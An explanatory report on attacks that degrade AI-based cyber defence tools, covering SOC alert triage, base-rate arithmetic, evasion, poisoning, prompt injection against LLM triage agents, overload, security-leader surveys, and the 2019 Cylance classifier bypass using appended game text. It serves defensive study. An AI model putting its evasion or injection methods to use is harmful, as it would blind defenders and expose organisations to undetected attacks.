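# Attacks on the Day-to-Day Reliability of AI-Based Cyber Defence Tools

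## What these tools do and what counts as reliable

AI-based cyber defence tools are programs that use trained models to spot attacks on an organisation's computers or help people decide how to respond. The spam filter is the oldest familiar example, and the newest are large language models that read security alerts and write up a verdict. Most people who rely on these tools work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Use is now routine. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78 per cent of security practitioners were using AI.

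Volume is the main reason. Computers, networks and security products send the SOC a constant stream of logs and other records, known as telemetry, and detection software turns some of it into alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. A person or a tool has to do the triage, which means deciding which alerts or files to investigate and in what order.

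These tools work on material that attackers supply, so an attacker who understands a tool may be able to make it inaccurate, slow, or so noisy that people ignore it. Many in the field worry that such interference will gradually make the tools less reliable in routine use, and that nobody will notice for a while. Whether they are right depends on what the tools do and what counts as a decline in reliability.

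### The path of one attachment

In an ordinary attack, someone in a company's accounts department gets an email with an invoice attached. The invoice contains a small program that will download ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment.

The mail filter is the first tool to examine a message. According to Microsoft's documentation, its filter checks the reputation of the sending server and whether the sender has the right to use the name on the message. Machine-learning models then examine the header, body and links. An antivirus engine scans the attachment, which is then opened in a sandbox (an isolated machine) to check its behaviour. Most of these models are classifiers, which are trained to give an item a score or a label such as malicious or benign. Google runs a similar system for Gmail on more than 300 billion attachments a week, and 63 per cent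 of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), Google also trained a language model on phishing, malware and spam, and the model reviews mail that users report as spam.

The attacker creates nearly everything the filter examines, including the subject line, the wording, the links and the entire attachment. The sender's reputation and the recipient's history of correspondence are harder to fake, although an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox gets both. Users' reports also feed back into the system, so anyone with a mailbox can slightly influence what the filter later treats as spam.

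Suppose the message gets through and the accountant opens the invoice. Endpoint detection, which is security software on the laptop itself, then checks the file. Microsoft puts a set of small classifiers on the device, each built for one file type, such as Office macros, PDF files or PowerShell scripts. They return a result within milliseconds. If the result is inconclusive, the laptop sends a description of the file, or the file itself, to larger models in the cloud. One of these is a deep neural network that analyses the file's full contents. Another uses a record of what the file did in a sandbox. The attacker has complete control over the contents but less over the behaviour, since ransomware can disguise its code in many ways but eventually has to encrypt something.

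Say the endpoint software finds the invoice suspicious and raises an alert without blocking it. The alert goes to the alert store, or SIEM (security information and event management system), which also holds telemetry from the rest of the company. Much of the detection at this step uses rules that match fixed patterns rather than learned models. People write these rules broadly to avoid missing attacks, so they often fire on legitimate activity. Some systems add anomaly detection, which models normal activity and flags departures from it. The attacker writes parts of these logs without owning them, because the logs record file names, typed commands and web-server requests much as the intruder entered them. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues built, 187 of the 225 attack alerts came from a single rule about web-server errors, and the intruder's own requests had caused those errors.

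The next tool is the AI analyst, a large language model that reads files, logs or alerts and gives a verdict, summary or recommendation. It can work alone or as an agent that calls other software and acts on the results. Microsoft sells an agent that starts work whenever a relevant alert appears, for instance when the accountant reports the email as phishing. The agent closes alerts it classes as false alarms and leaves incidents it classes as malicious open for a human. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced the agent's general release for phishing, along with a language-model system for grading the mail that customers send to Microsoft. Humans had done most of that grading before, slowly and inconsistently, so the comparison is with that record rather than with ideal human judgement. This step also gives the attacker a new opportunity, because the email and the agent's instructions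 are both text, and the agent may treat text in the email as instructions.

The last check is a human analyst. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent fourteen months inside a university's SOC and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The assistant looks up a suspicious address in threat-intelligence services, finds which internal machine contacted it, identifies that machine's owner, and drafts a report. It has read-only access, and an analyst closes the ticket and is responsible for the decision. Analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of cases. The assistant attached screenshots of its sources so that people could check them, and the reuse may well have been justified. Still, an analyst who works from a model's draft is a less independent check than an organisation chart would suggest. An attacker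 can influence this last step indirectly, through whatever the earlier tools pass along. In Microsoft's arrangement, an alert that the agent has closed is no longer queued for human review.

### Four parts of reliability

A tool in this chain can miss threats, raise false alarms, fail to finish its analysis, or behave differently from one day to the next. It can easily fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

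The first two have standard measures. Recall is the share of real threats that a tool catches. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are real threats. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a tool wrongly flags. People mix up the last two constantly, so it helps to write them out:

- recall = threats flagged ÷ all threats
- precision = threats flagged ÷ everything flagged
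- false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold at which the tool acts. A lower threshold catches more threats but disrupts more innocent users. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) is an unusually frank account of the harm that choice can do. On 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded new ransomware disguised as a Flash update. A classifier in Microsoft's cloud gave it an 81.6 per cent probability of being malware. The file was allowed to run because the default blocking threshold was 90 per cent, set to avoid blocking legitimate programs. After a sandbox recorded the ransomware's behaviour, another model gave a probability of 90.7 per cent, and the service blocked the file for the next customer who encountered it, fourteen minutes after the first. By then there were nine victims.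 Nobody had tampered with the classifier, and it had correctly labelled the file as malware.

Tsegai and colleagues show that recall can be very poor even when false alarms appear to be under control. They gave language-model agents single alerts and made them search a live alert store for evidence before closing or escalating each one. Again, no attacker was targeting the agents. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts, and sent only 8.5 to 14.0 per cent of all alerts to a human. When a search found nothing, the agents tended to treat this as evidence that the alert was harmless, and four of the five designs dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts for which this happened. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

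The same team then built an agent in which one model proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. That version missed 3.1 per cent and escalated 18.4 per cent. This is an impressive improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test came from an intruder noisily scanning a web server, and only two came from the later stage in which the intruder gained higher privileges.

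A tool also has to finish its work in time. The university assistant that Banstola and colleagues built stops any run that exceeds its time budget and reports it as failed. Microsoft's agent needs paid computing capacity, and if it runs under an ordinary user account, it stops when the account's authentication expires and stays stopped until somebody renews it. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the delay for existing language-model approaches at three to five seconds per alert. At that rate, 10,000 alerts handled one after another would take between 8 and 14 hours. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but costs more. When no verdict arrives, the tool must either fail open, letting the item pass, or fail closed, holding it for another check.

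Consistency is the part of reliability that people measure least. The same attachment should get the same verdict on Tuesday as on Monday unless somebody has deliberately changed the tool, but verdicts can vary for many reasons that don't involve an attack. Analysts can correct Microsoft's agent on reported emails, and the agent stores approved corrections as lessons that affect its later verdicts on similar mail. The university analysts kept several versions of their assistant's standing instructions and switched between them. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, stresses that the triage criteria themselves change, and cites interviews that found lasting disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts. Concept drift, a model's loss of accuracy as the world becomes less like its training data, can also change verdicts, with or without an attacker.

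Few teams collect the data they would need to see any of this. In Bromiley's survey, 45 per cent tracked the time and money that AI saved them, but only 25 per cent tracked recall and 17 per cent tracked the false-positive rate.

### Why a 1 per cent error rate can be terrible

A detector with error rates that look excellent can still overwhelm its users with false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) worked out the arithmetic behind this for computer security. To use rounder numbers than Axelsson's, suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector has 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

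| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

So the detector raises 10,098 alerts, and 99 of them are real. Precision is just under 1 per cent. Nothing is wrong with the detector; there are simply so many harmless events that 1 per cent of them swamps everything else. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

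P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

where P(A|I) is recall and P(A|not I) is the false-positive rate. When P(I) is tiny, the second term in the brackets takes over.

Axelsson's own case was harsher, with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for about two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, cutting recall from 100 to 70 per cent lowers the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 per cent, whereas raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to around 2 per cent. Axelsson guessed that operators would stop trusting the detector well before that, perhaps when half its alarms were false. The evidence for this came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had run the experiment on security staff.

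Automated detection can still work in a chain of tools, because each step passes on a higher proportion of real threats. Published figures for the redesigned agent from Tsegai and colleagues imply about 12 false escalations among 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 per cent. If that agent triaged the 10,098 alerts at its test rates, roughly 96 of the 99 real threats would reach a human, together with about 117 false alarms, so close to half of the alerts the human read would be real threats. This estimate is generous, since it assumes the agent would do as well on these alerts as it did in the test, but it explains why SOCs want AI analysts so much and shows how much depends on them. With the one of the five ordinary designs that missed the fewest threats, about 40 of the 99 real threats would be wrongly closed at that step.

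Missed attacks are hard to spot in these numbers. Only one of the 989,902 events in the table that raised no alert is malicious, and a detector that lost half its recall would still raise almost as many alerts as before.

### Four routes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on AI partly by what the attacker can control. Four routes of attack matter for defence tools.

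Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a working model misjudges it. The attacker needs to control only the item, and the attack lowers the model's recall. Researchers demonstrated it against spam filters in 2004, and many academic papers have since treated it as an optimisation problem. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that somebody had altered to fool it. The alterations included cropping, masking and blurring images.

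Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a model learns. The attacker needs a way into the learning process, such as users' spam reports, a shared collection of malware samples, or an analyst's corrections. Poisoning can cause missed threats or false alarms, and its effect outlasts any single email, which makes it the most direct threat to consistency. Axelsson listed the risk that an attacker might teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal as a known weakness of anomaly detection, and published attacks on worm detection and spam filters followed in 2006 and 2008.

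Only tools built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the invoice case, the attacker would add a passage to the email or the file meant for the triage agent, not the accountant. The attacker might want a false "harmless" verdict, or might want to stop the analysis altogether. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model and only needs to control something it will later read.

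Overload is a crude attack that sends more items, or items that take more work to process, than the tool or the people behind it can handle. It falls under what Vassilev and colleagues call availability breakdown, the disruption of timely and reliable access to a system. Poisoning and prompt injection can also cause availability breakdown, but overload differs in that every verdict may be correct while the queue still grows faster than anyone can clear it. The human side of the problem long predates AI. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the burglar's rule that the time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

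All four differ from the use of AI to attack ordinary targets, though surveys tend to count the two together. In Bromiley's survey, 78 per cent of organisations reported confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled attacks", a category that included deepfakes (45 per cent), AI-generated phishing (44 per cent) and adversarial attacks on AI models (42 per cent). An attacker who uses a language model to write a more convincing invoice email is targeting the accountant. If the attacker also tunes the wording to get past the mail filter, that part is evasion, whether a person or a model does the writing.

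An intruder with enough access may instead switch the security product off. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity, and it is practical to separate them here too, because other software can look for a security product that has stopped running. Microsoft's agent, for example, handles alerts about the suspicious termination of a security process. A tool that an attacker has misled, however, keeps running and giving verdicts. This can lead to silent degradation, a fall in a tool's performance that its usual dashboards do not show.

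## What surveys say security leaders fear

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether security leaders expect attacks on the reliability of their own AI defence tools. The closest published survey questions are about AI in general or about attackers who use AI, and most come from companies that sell security products or advice. Security leaders may still be highly concerned, since the people who pay for a defence tool have good reason to worry if attackers can make it worse without anyone noticing.

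BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a poll by SandboxAQ, a security vendor, in which 74 per cent of just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU were "highly concerned" about AI-enhanced cyberattacks. (A CISO is a chief information security officer.) Such attacks include AI-written invoice emails, so someone could be very worried about them without ever having thought about the mail filter's classifier.

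### The nearest questions

The best evidence for the claim comes from *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), the consultancy PwC's survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, conducted from May to July 2026. Half of the security leaders surveyed named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, followed by cloud-related threats (40 per cent), third-party breaches (34 per cent) and ransomware (33 per cent).

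This is a clear result from a large sample, but "AI systems" covers a bank's customer chatbot and a retailer's pricing model as well as a SOC's triage agent. Feeling unprepared for a threat is also different from fearing it. A company that has spent ten years preparing for ransomware may feel fairly ready and still expect ransomware to do the most damage.

PwC also asked which AI-enabled attacks leaders felt least prepared for. The top answers were autonomous botnets (53 per cent), adversarial attacks (52 per cent) and data poisoning (52 per cent). Autonomous botnets are networks of hijacked computers directed by AI, and adversarial attacks here include evasion. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, explains that the figures count everyone who ranked an attack in their top five, so one person could choose all three. Muncaster (2026),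 in the news article *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, instead wrote that 52 per cent considered adversarial attacks "the biggest cyber preparedness gap". That can't be right, because the three shares add up to 157 per cent.

It is also hard to say whether the worry is growing. In PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, a year earlier, cloud-related threats led the list with 33 per cent, but PwC asked for a top three that time, which lowers every percentage. According to PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026), the AI scenarios that organisations feared most in that edition all involved attackers using AI: AI-powered malware (62 per cent), AI-powered supply-chain attacks (56 per cent) and deepfakes (48 per cent).

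Tampering with models tends to rank low when it is listed alongside other AI risks. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 34 per cent of respondents chose model integrity risks, such as poisoning and adversarial attacks, as a top concern about AI use in an organisation's computing environment. These risks ranked sixth of eight, far behind exposure of sensitive data at 61 per cent. The question covered all of an organisation's AI, not only its defence tools. The respondents were more than 1,500 CISOs, IT leaders, administrators and practitioners, according to a Cloud Security Alliance summary. Darktrace sells AI-based defence tools, and 96 per cent of respondents in the same research thought defensive AI significantly improved their capabilities.

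The publisher O'Reilly got an even lower figure when it polled 209 security professionals in September 2026. Only 11 per cent were worried about prompt injection (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). Forty-nine per cent worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools, and the same share worried about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output. Leaks also came first, at 30 per cent, among the 873 executives, academics and public-sector leaders in Barracuda's *Survey surfaces growing awareness of AI security risks* (2026).

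One survey result does concern attackers beating a defence tool. Bitdefender, which sells endpoint protection, surveyed more than 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries, and 52.5 per cent named AI-driven evasion of traditional endpoint detection as a top AI threat, according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026). Endpoint products often contain trained classifiers, so some respondents were probably thinking of attacks that evade AI-based tools. But the word "traditional" suggests otherwise, and respondents could easily have read the option as an argument for replacing older products with AI ones.

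Some surveys have no obvious category for attacks on AI-based defence tools, such as an attack on a phishing classifier. In March 2026, the consultancy BCG and the research firm GLG asked 302 security leaders which AI-related threats they had experienced. The categories in BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) were social engineering, malware, fraud, exploitation of software flaws, vulnerable AI-generated code, staff use of unapproved AI, and leaks of data to AI tools. AI-enabled attacks were reported by 89 per cent of the leaders, and significant operational or financial impact by 35 per cent.

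### What SANS found

The SANS Institute, a security training company, ran the survey that covers defence tools in the most detail. Its July 2026 report, by Bromiley, draws on 536 IT and security practitioners and a separate group of 57 CISOs and other senior leaders. Backslash Security, a vendor, sponsored the report, and Bromiley works for another security company.

Leaders' top concerns, at 42 per cent each, were whether vendors' AI works (efficacy) and how vendors treat customers' data (data responsibility). The skills gap and the lack of transparency in AI decisions followed at 33 per cent each. Bromiley concludes that leaders look outward to the AI supply chain "more than at the tools' day-to-day reliability". Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that leaders are highly concerned about reliability in routine use, let alone about attackers reducing it.

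The ranking is weak evidence, because if all 57 answered, 42 per cent is 24 people and 33 per cent is 19, so only five people separate the top item from the next two. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 42 per cent would be about 13 points either way. Bromiley also draws too sharp a contrast between vendors and reliability, since a leader who doubts that a vendor's product works is at least partly worried about reliability. The published results do not show whether respondents could choose interference by an attacker as a concern. The practitioners' matching figures came from a question about the challenges of integrating AI, where few people would think to mention attackers.

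SANS also asked leaders how their priority had moved over the past year. Sixty-three per cent had moved towards using AI for defence and 16 per cent towards protecting against AI-enabled threats. Bromiley treats this as a gap in preparation, and it may be, but it also suggests that these leaders don't expect attackers to turn their new tools against them.

Practitioners were much more likely to report problems. Sixty-three per cent said AI had significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats, up from 45 per cent in 2025. The most common complaints were false positives and alert fatigue, difficulty recognising new kinds of threat, and hallucination, where a model gives a confident but false answer. SANS also asked how often in the past 12 months an AI security tool had given guidance that misled the team. Thirty-two per cent said never, 23 per cent said one to five times, and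 42 per cent said six times or more.

Wider use seems the most likely explanation for the rise from 45 to 63 per cent, which need not mean that the tools got worse. Active use of AI in security went from 50 to 78 per cent over the same year, and Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, thinks teams are "finally running it at a scale where the cracks show". Teams also gave the tools harder work. The most common use in 2025 was anomaly detection, and a year later it was incident investigation, where there are more ways to be wrong.

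The only SANS figure on attacks against AI itself is that 42 per cent of practitioners reported adversarial attacks on AI models. The question was which AI-enabled attack techniques they had "observed or experienced", and it did not specify whose models were attacked or whether the attacks succeeded. More than a third of the respondents worked in technology or cybersecurity companies, which often build their own models and may also see attacks on customers' models. Some of the 42 per cent had presumably seen attacks on a malware classifier or a triage agent, but the answers do not show how many.

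### Error, overselling and interference

These surveys mix three worries that need different remedies. A tool can make mistakes without interference, a vendor can promise more than the product delivers, and an attacker can cause mistakes on purpose. Checking a tool's output more often, for example, will catch some ordinary errors but won't reveal that a vendor tested the product on unrealistically easy data.

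There is plenty of evidence that AI tools make ordinary errors. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 who work with AI, and 89 per cent had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) adds that 65 per cent now spend more time deciding when to trust a recommendation. The security company Trend Micro analysed more than 3,000 responses from 88 countries in 2025 and found that only about a fifth expressed concern about the accuracy and reliability of AI security tools. The two results are compatible, since most people who have seen one of these tools make a mistake may still think it is worth having.

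A more positive survey supports that reading. Rapid7, which sells security monitoring, commissioned the research firm Omdia to question 500 security professionals. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 97 per cent reported positive outcomes and 98 per cent said AI reduced alert fatigue, which SANS practitioners listed among AI's main failures. Analysts may have fewer alerts than before but still too many. But I'd still discount the 98 per cent figure, because it comes from a vendor's survey and almost no question about workplace software gets such agreement unless its wording encourages it.

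Doubts about vendors are also common. BCG writes that many companies overpromise on products that make little real use of AI and don't deliver better outcomes. In its survey, 44 per cent were waiting for stronger AI governance and clearer value from vendors before going further with AI security tools. Yet while 69 per cent of the organisations in the SANS survey run AI-specific assessments of their suppliers, 47 per cent of that same group trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Executives in the Omdia survey were 1.6 times as likely as operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their data. Rapid7 gives this ratio without the underlying shares, so it could mean 16 per cent against 10 or 80 against 50.

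Evidence of interference is much weaker, although the headline numbers are large. The security firm Red Canary surveyed 550 security leaders in the US and other Western countries, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43 per cent of their organisations had experienced a cyber incident related to their AI tools. That would include an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*, 15 per cent of respondents reported a security incident related to generative AI in the past year. Lakera sells protection for AI systems and counted biased outputs as well as prompt injection and data leaks, so neither its commercial interest nor its definition obviously explains the lower figure. The gap probably reflects who answered and what they took "incident" to mean more than how often attackers strike.

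In a Censuswide survey of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK, 26 per cent said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI*. The survey was commissioned by ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform. BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* describes data poisoning as hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results. To confirm this, a manager would need to find the bad records, link them to a change in the model's behaviour and rule out an innocent mistake. It is hard to believe that a quarter of organisations have done so. Many respondents may have counted suspicions, or any bad data that reached an AI system. The question also covered every kind of AI, not just cyber defence tools.

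### Why adoption figures range from 25 to 78 per cent

How much this matters depends on how many organisations rely on AI for defence, and the surveys seem to disagree about that too. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) presents figures published in October 2026 by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint as a sign of reluctance. In those figures, 25 per cent of teams were actively using agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, 20 per cent were running a pilot, 35 per cent were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20 per cent had no plans to adopt it. One respondent said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". Other obstacles included data leaks, cost, regulation and the difficulty of auditing an agent's work. Palmer lists no concerns about attackers manipulating the agent.

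The 78 per cent in the SANS survey is a much broader measure, counting any active use of AI in a security strategy. The most common tools were Microsoft Copilot (53 per cent) and ChatGPT (42 per cent), so an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry could count as a user there but not in Flashpoint's figures. The samples also differ. All 536 SANS practitioners worked for organisations that were already using AI or planning to, while Flashpoint's report covers threat-intelligence programmes at large organisations, according to *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026). *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026) also ties Flashpoint's adoption figure to threat intelligence, which is research on attackers and their methods. A company might use AI to triage alerts without using an agent for that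 research.

Other surveys show the same drop between any use of AI and serious use. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* summarises a separate SANS study of security operations centres. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* covers a poll by the vendor Gurucul and Cybersecurity Insiders of more than 700 security leaders. The consultancy EY found that 95 per cent of security leaders were deploying AI in security operations, but 67 per cent of respondents were still piloting it.

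| Survey | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| SANS AI survey, in Bromiley | 78% actively use AI in security | about 35% have it in mature production or beyond |
| SANS SOC survey, in Elastic | 79% of SOCs use AI tools | 36% have built them into a defined workflow |
| Gurucul, in BetaNews | 87% deploy, pilot or evaluate AI SOC tools | 31% use them across core detection and response |
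| Flashpoint, in Palmer | 45% use or pilot agentic AI | 25% actively use it |

The 35 per cent in the first row comes from multiplying the 78 per cent who use AI by the 45 per cent of those users who described their deployment as mature, mission-critical or fully autonomous. So about a third of organisations seem to depend on AI in their security work, and many more are trying it out.

Even fewer, 22 per cent in PwC's survey, would authorise AI agents to take defensive actions without human approval. In the same survey, 55 per cent put the technology's reliability and maturity among their top three barriers to giving agents more autonomy. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), a vendor's poll of 100 CISOs, 22 per cent were ready to automate first-level SOC work fully, although 84 per cent thought agents should be doing that work.

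### Should leaders be more worried?

The low rankings may reflect unfamiliarity more than judgement. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly considers the 11 per cent for prompt injection too low, and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 per cent of résumés. If job applicants do this, criminals can too, and some malware already contains text aimed at the AI tools that analyse it.

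Leaders also plan to use AI where it will encounter the most attacker-supplied material. In a 2025 survey of CISOs by the investment firm Team8, nearly 40 per cent called securing AI agents an unsolved problem, and the report noted that attackers can trick them. Yet 77 per cent expected junior SOC analysts to be the first people replaced by autonomous agents, according to Claims Journal (2025). Those analysts do much of the triage. In PwC's survey, 47 per cent of respondents were fairly comfortable with letting agents quarantine or delete phishing emails, a task in which the attacker writes nearly everything the agent reads. BCG found that less than 20 per cent of organisations had adopted prompt injection detection, though it asked only 70 people.

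There is a good case for treating attacks on models as a lesser concern. Most of these companies have something to sell to worried customers, yet their surveys rarely rank such attacks near the top when the options include leaks and careless staff. Casework gives some support to that ranking. Sophos' *AI Security 2026*, which draws on the company's incident response and on observations from more than 625,000 customers, found that AI mostly helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster, with limited evidence of entirely new types of attack. CIO Dive reports a warning from the security company Arctic Wolf that attention to AI is distracting leaders from risks they already know. If an AI tool misleads a SOC every month or two when no attacker is involved, fixing that is more urgent than protecting the tool from attack.

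Security leaders worry about AI-assisted attacks, leaks, vendors and wrong answers. The specific fear that attackers will wear down their AI defences is mostly inferred from broader survey questions, so the case for doubting that leaders currently hold it is the stronger one. But their opinions are a poor guide to the size of the risk. An attacker can degrade a tool without the team noticing, in which case the team won't report it in a survey, and teams that have just read about poisoning may blame an attacker for an ordinary mistake.

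## Malware disguised from a trained classifier: the Cylance case

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that it could make CylancePROTECT, a commercial AI antivirus product, accept well-known malware as harmless. Its maker, BlackBerry Cylance, was a leading vendor of such products. The researchers changed the malware without disabling or tampering with the product, so this was an evasion attack. It worked because of how a classifier turns a file into a score.

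### From a file to a verdict

A malware classifier judges a program by its features rather than by following its logic as a programmer would. Software called a parser first measures the file and records the results as features. A feature can be almost anything measurable, such as the file's size, the Windows functions it uses, or whether it contains a certain piece of text. The model then combines the features into one score. During training, it learns to move the score towards "malicious" for features that appear mostly in malware and towards "benign" for features common in ordinary software. If the score reaches a threshold, the product blocks the file.

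Here is an invented classifier that adds up points and blocks any file scoring 60 or more:

| Feature | Malware as written | Same malware with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Reads other programs' memory | +40 | +40 |
| Contains compressed code | +25 | +25 |
| Has no publisher's signature | +15 | +15 |
| Contains text common in ordinary software | 0 | −45 |
| Score | 80 | 35 |
| Verdict | Malicious | Harmless |

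The computer never runs the added text, so the malware steals the same passwords as before. Real models are more complicated, but many compute something close to this kind of sum. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) showed in *More Is Never Less* that the first layer of a common type of neural-network detector sums a set of numbers for each feature it finds, which lets harmless features cancel out malicious ones.

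An attacker also has more freedom with malware than with most targets. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compare it with a phishing email that carries a bank's logo. The attacker can alter the logo only slightly, because the victim still has to recognise it. The victim doesn't look inside a program, so the attacker can add features freely. Removing them is harder, since the malware may need them to work, and a criminal who rents malware may not have its source code.

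### What Skylight Cyber found

TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* identifies the researchers as Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who explained their work in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). Cylance shipped its model inside the product, and the product's detailed logs showed each file's score, so the researchers could study the model on their own computer and score as many files as they wanted.

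The model used about 7,000 features, many of which depended on whether a file contained particular pieces of text. It scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless, the reverse of the scale in the invented example.

A second component worked partly as an allow-list. It compared each file with a few dozen stored profiles of known program families, and a close match could override the main model's verdict. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added this component to correct the main model's mistakes. One of the profiles was named after a popular online game.

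The researchers considered making malware resemble an allowed profile, but a match depended on thousands of features, some very hard to change. Instead, they reasoned from the list that if the game had caused enough trouble to need its own profile, Cylance might also have retrained the main model to accept it, and the model might now give the game's text too much weight. They added text from the game to a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

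The main model itself misclassified the malware, so Cylance could not have fixed the problem by deleting one entry from the allow-list. The researchers used the list only to work out where to look.

Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware families on a May 2019 list from the Center for Internet Security. It then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. The first round succeeded with more than 83 per cent of them, according to Paganini's *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* (2019). A stronger version of the same treatment raised this to 88.54 per cent, or 340 files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, gives the success rate in Cylance's own tests as 50 per cent. It also cites a reported rate of about 85 per cent and says the attack would take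 little effort at either rate. That seems right, because an attacker who fails with one malicious file can try another.

### The company's reply

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without giving BlackBerry Cylance time to prepare a fix. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) first confirmed that attackers could use the flaw to bypass "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July the company narrowed this to one of several anti-malware components, "in certain circumstances", and denied that the bypass was universal. It had already corrected the scoring in its cloud service, and promised new software for customers' computers within days.

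To fix the flaw, Cylance added checks to the parser to detect manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar tricks harder to find. It did not expect them to end the problem, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade detection. The center based this judgement on an analogy with image recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit attackers more.

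BlackBerry Cylance then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the updated product with the same technique and some others. *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (BlackBerry Cylance, 6 September 2019) reports that the product's machine-learning features caught every variation, but does not give the number of samples. A day later, Skylight reported that its original trick still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Both reports could be true, since SE Labs tested the business edition.

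### Scores that reached outsiders

Skylight could work quickly because it saw a score after every change. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can't tell whether a change helped unless it was enough to get the file through. Attackers can sometimes get scores even when the model stays on the vendor's own servers.

Proofpoint's software, which filters companies' email, leaked its spam scores by writing them into message headers, the technical lines that most people never see. According to the National Vulnerability Database's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, outsiders could collect these scores, use them to train a copycat model, and study the copy to learn which emails would get favourable scores. The record covers versions up to 8 September 2019.

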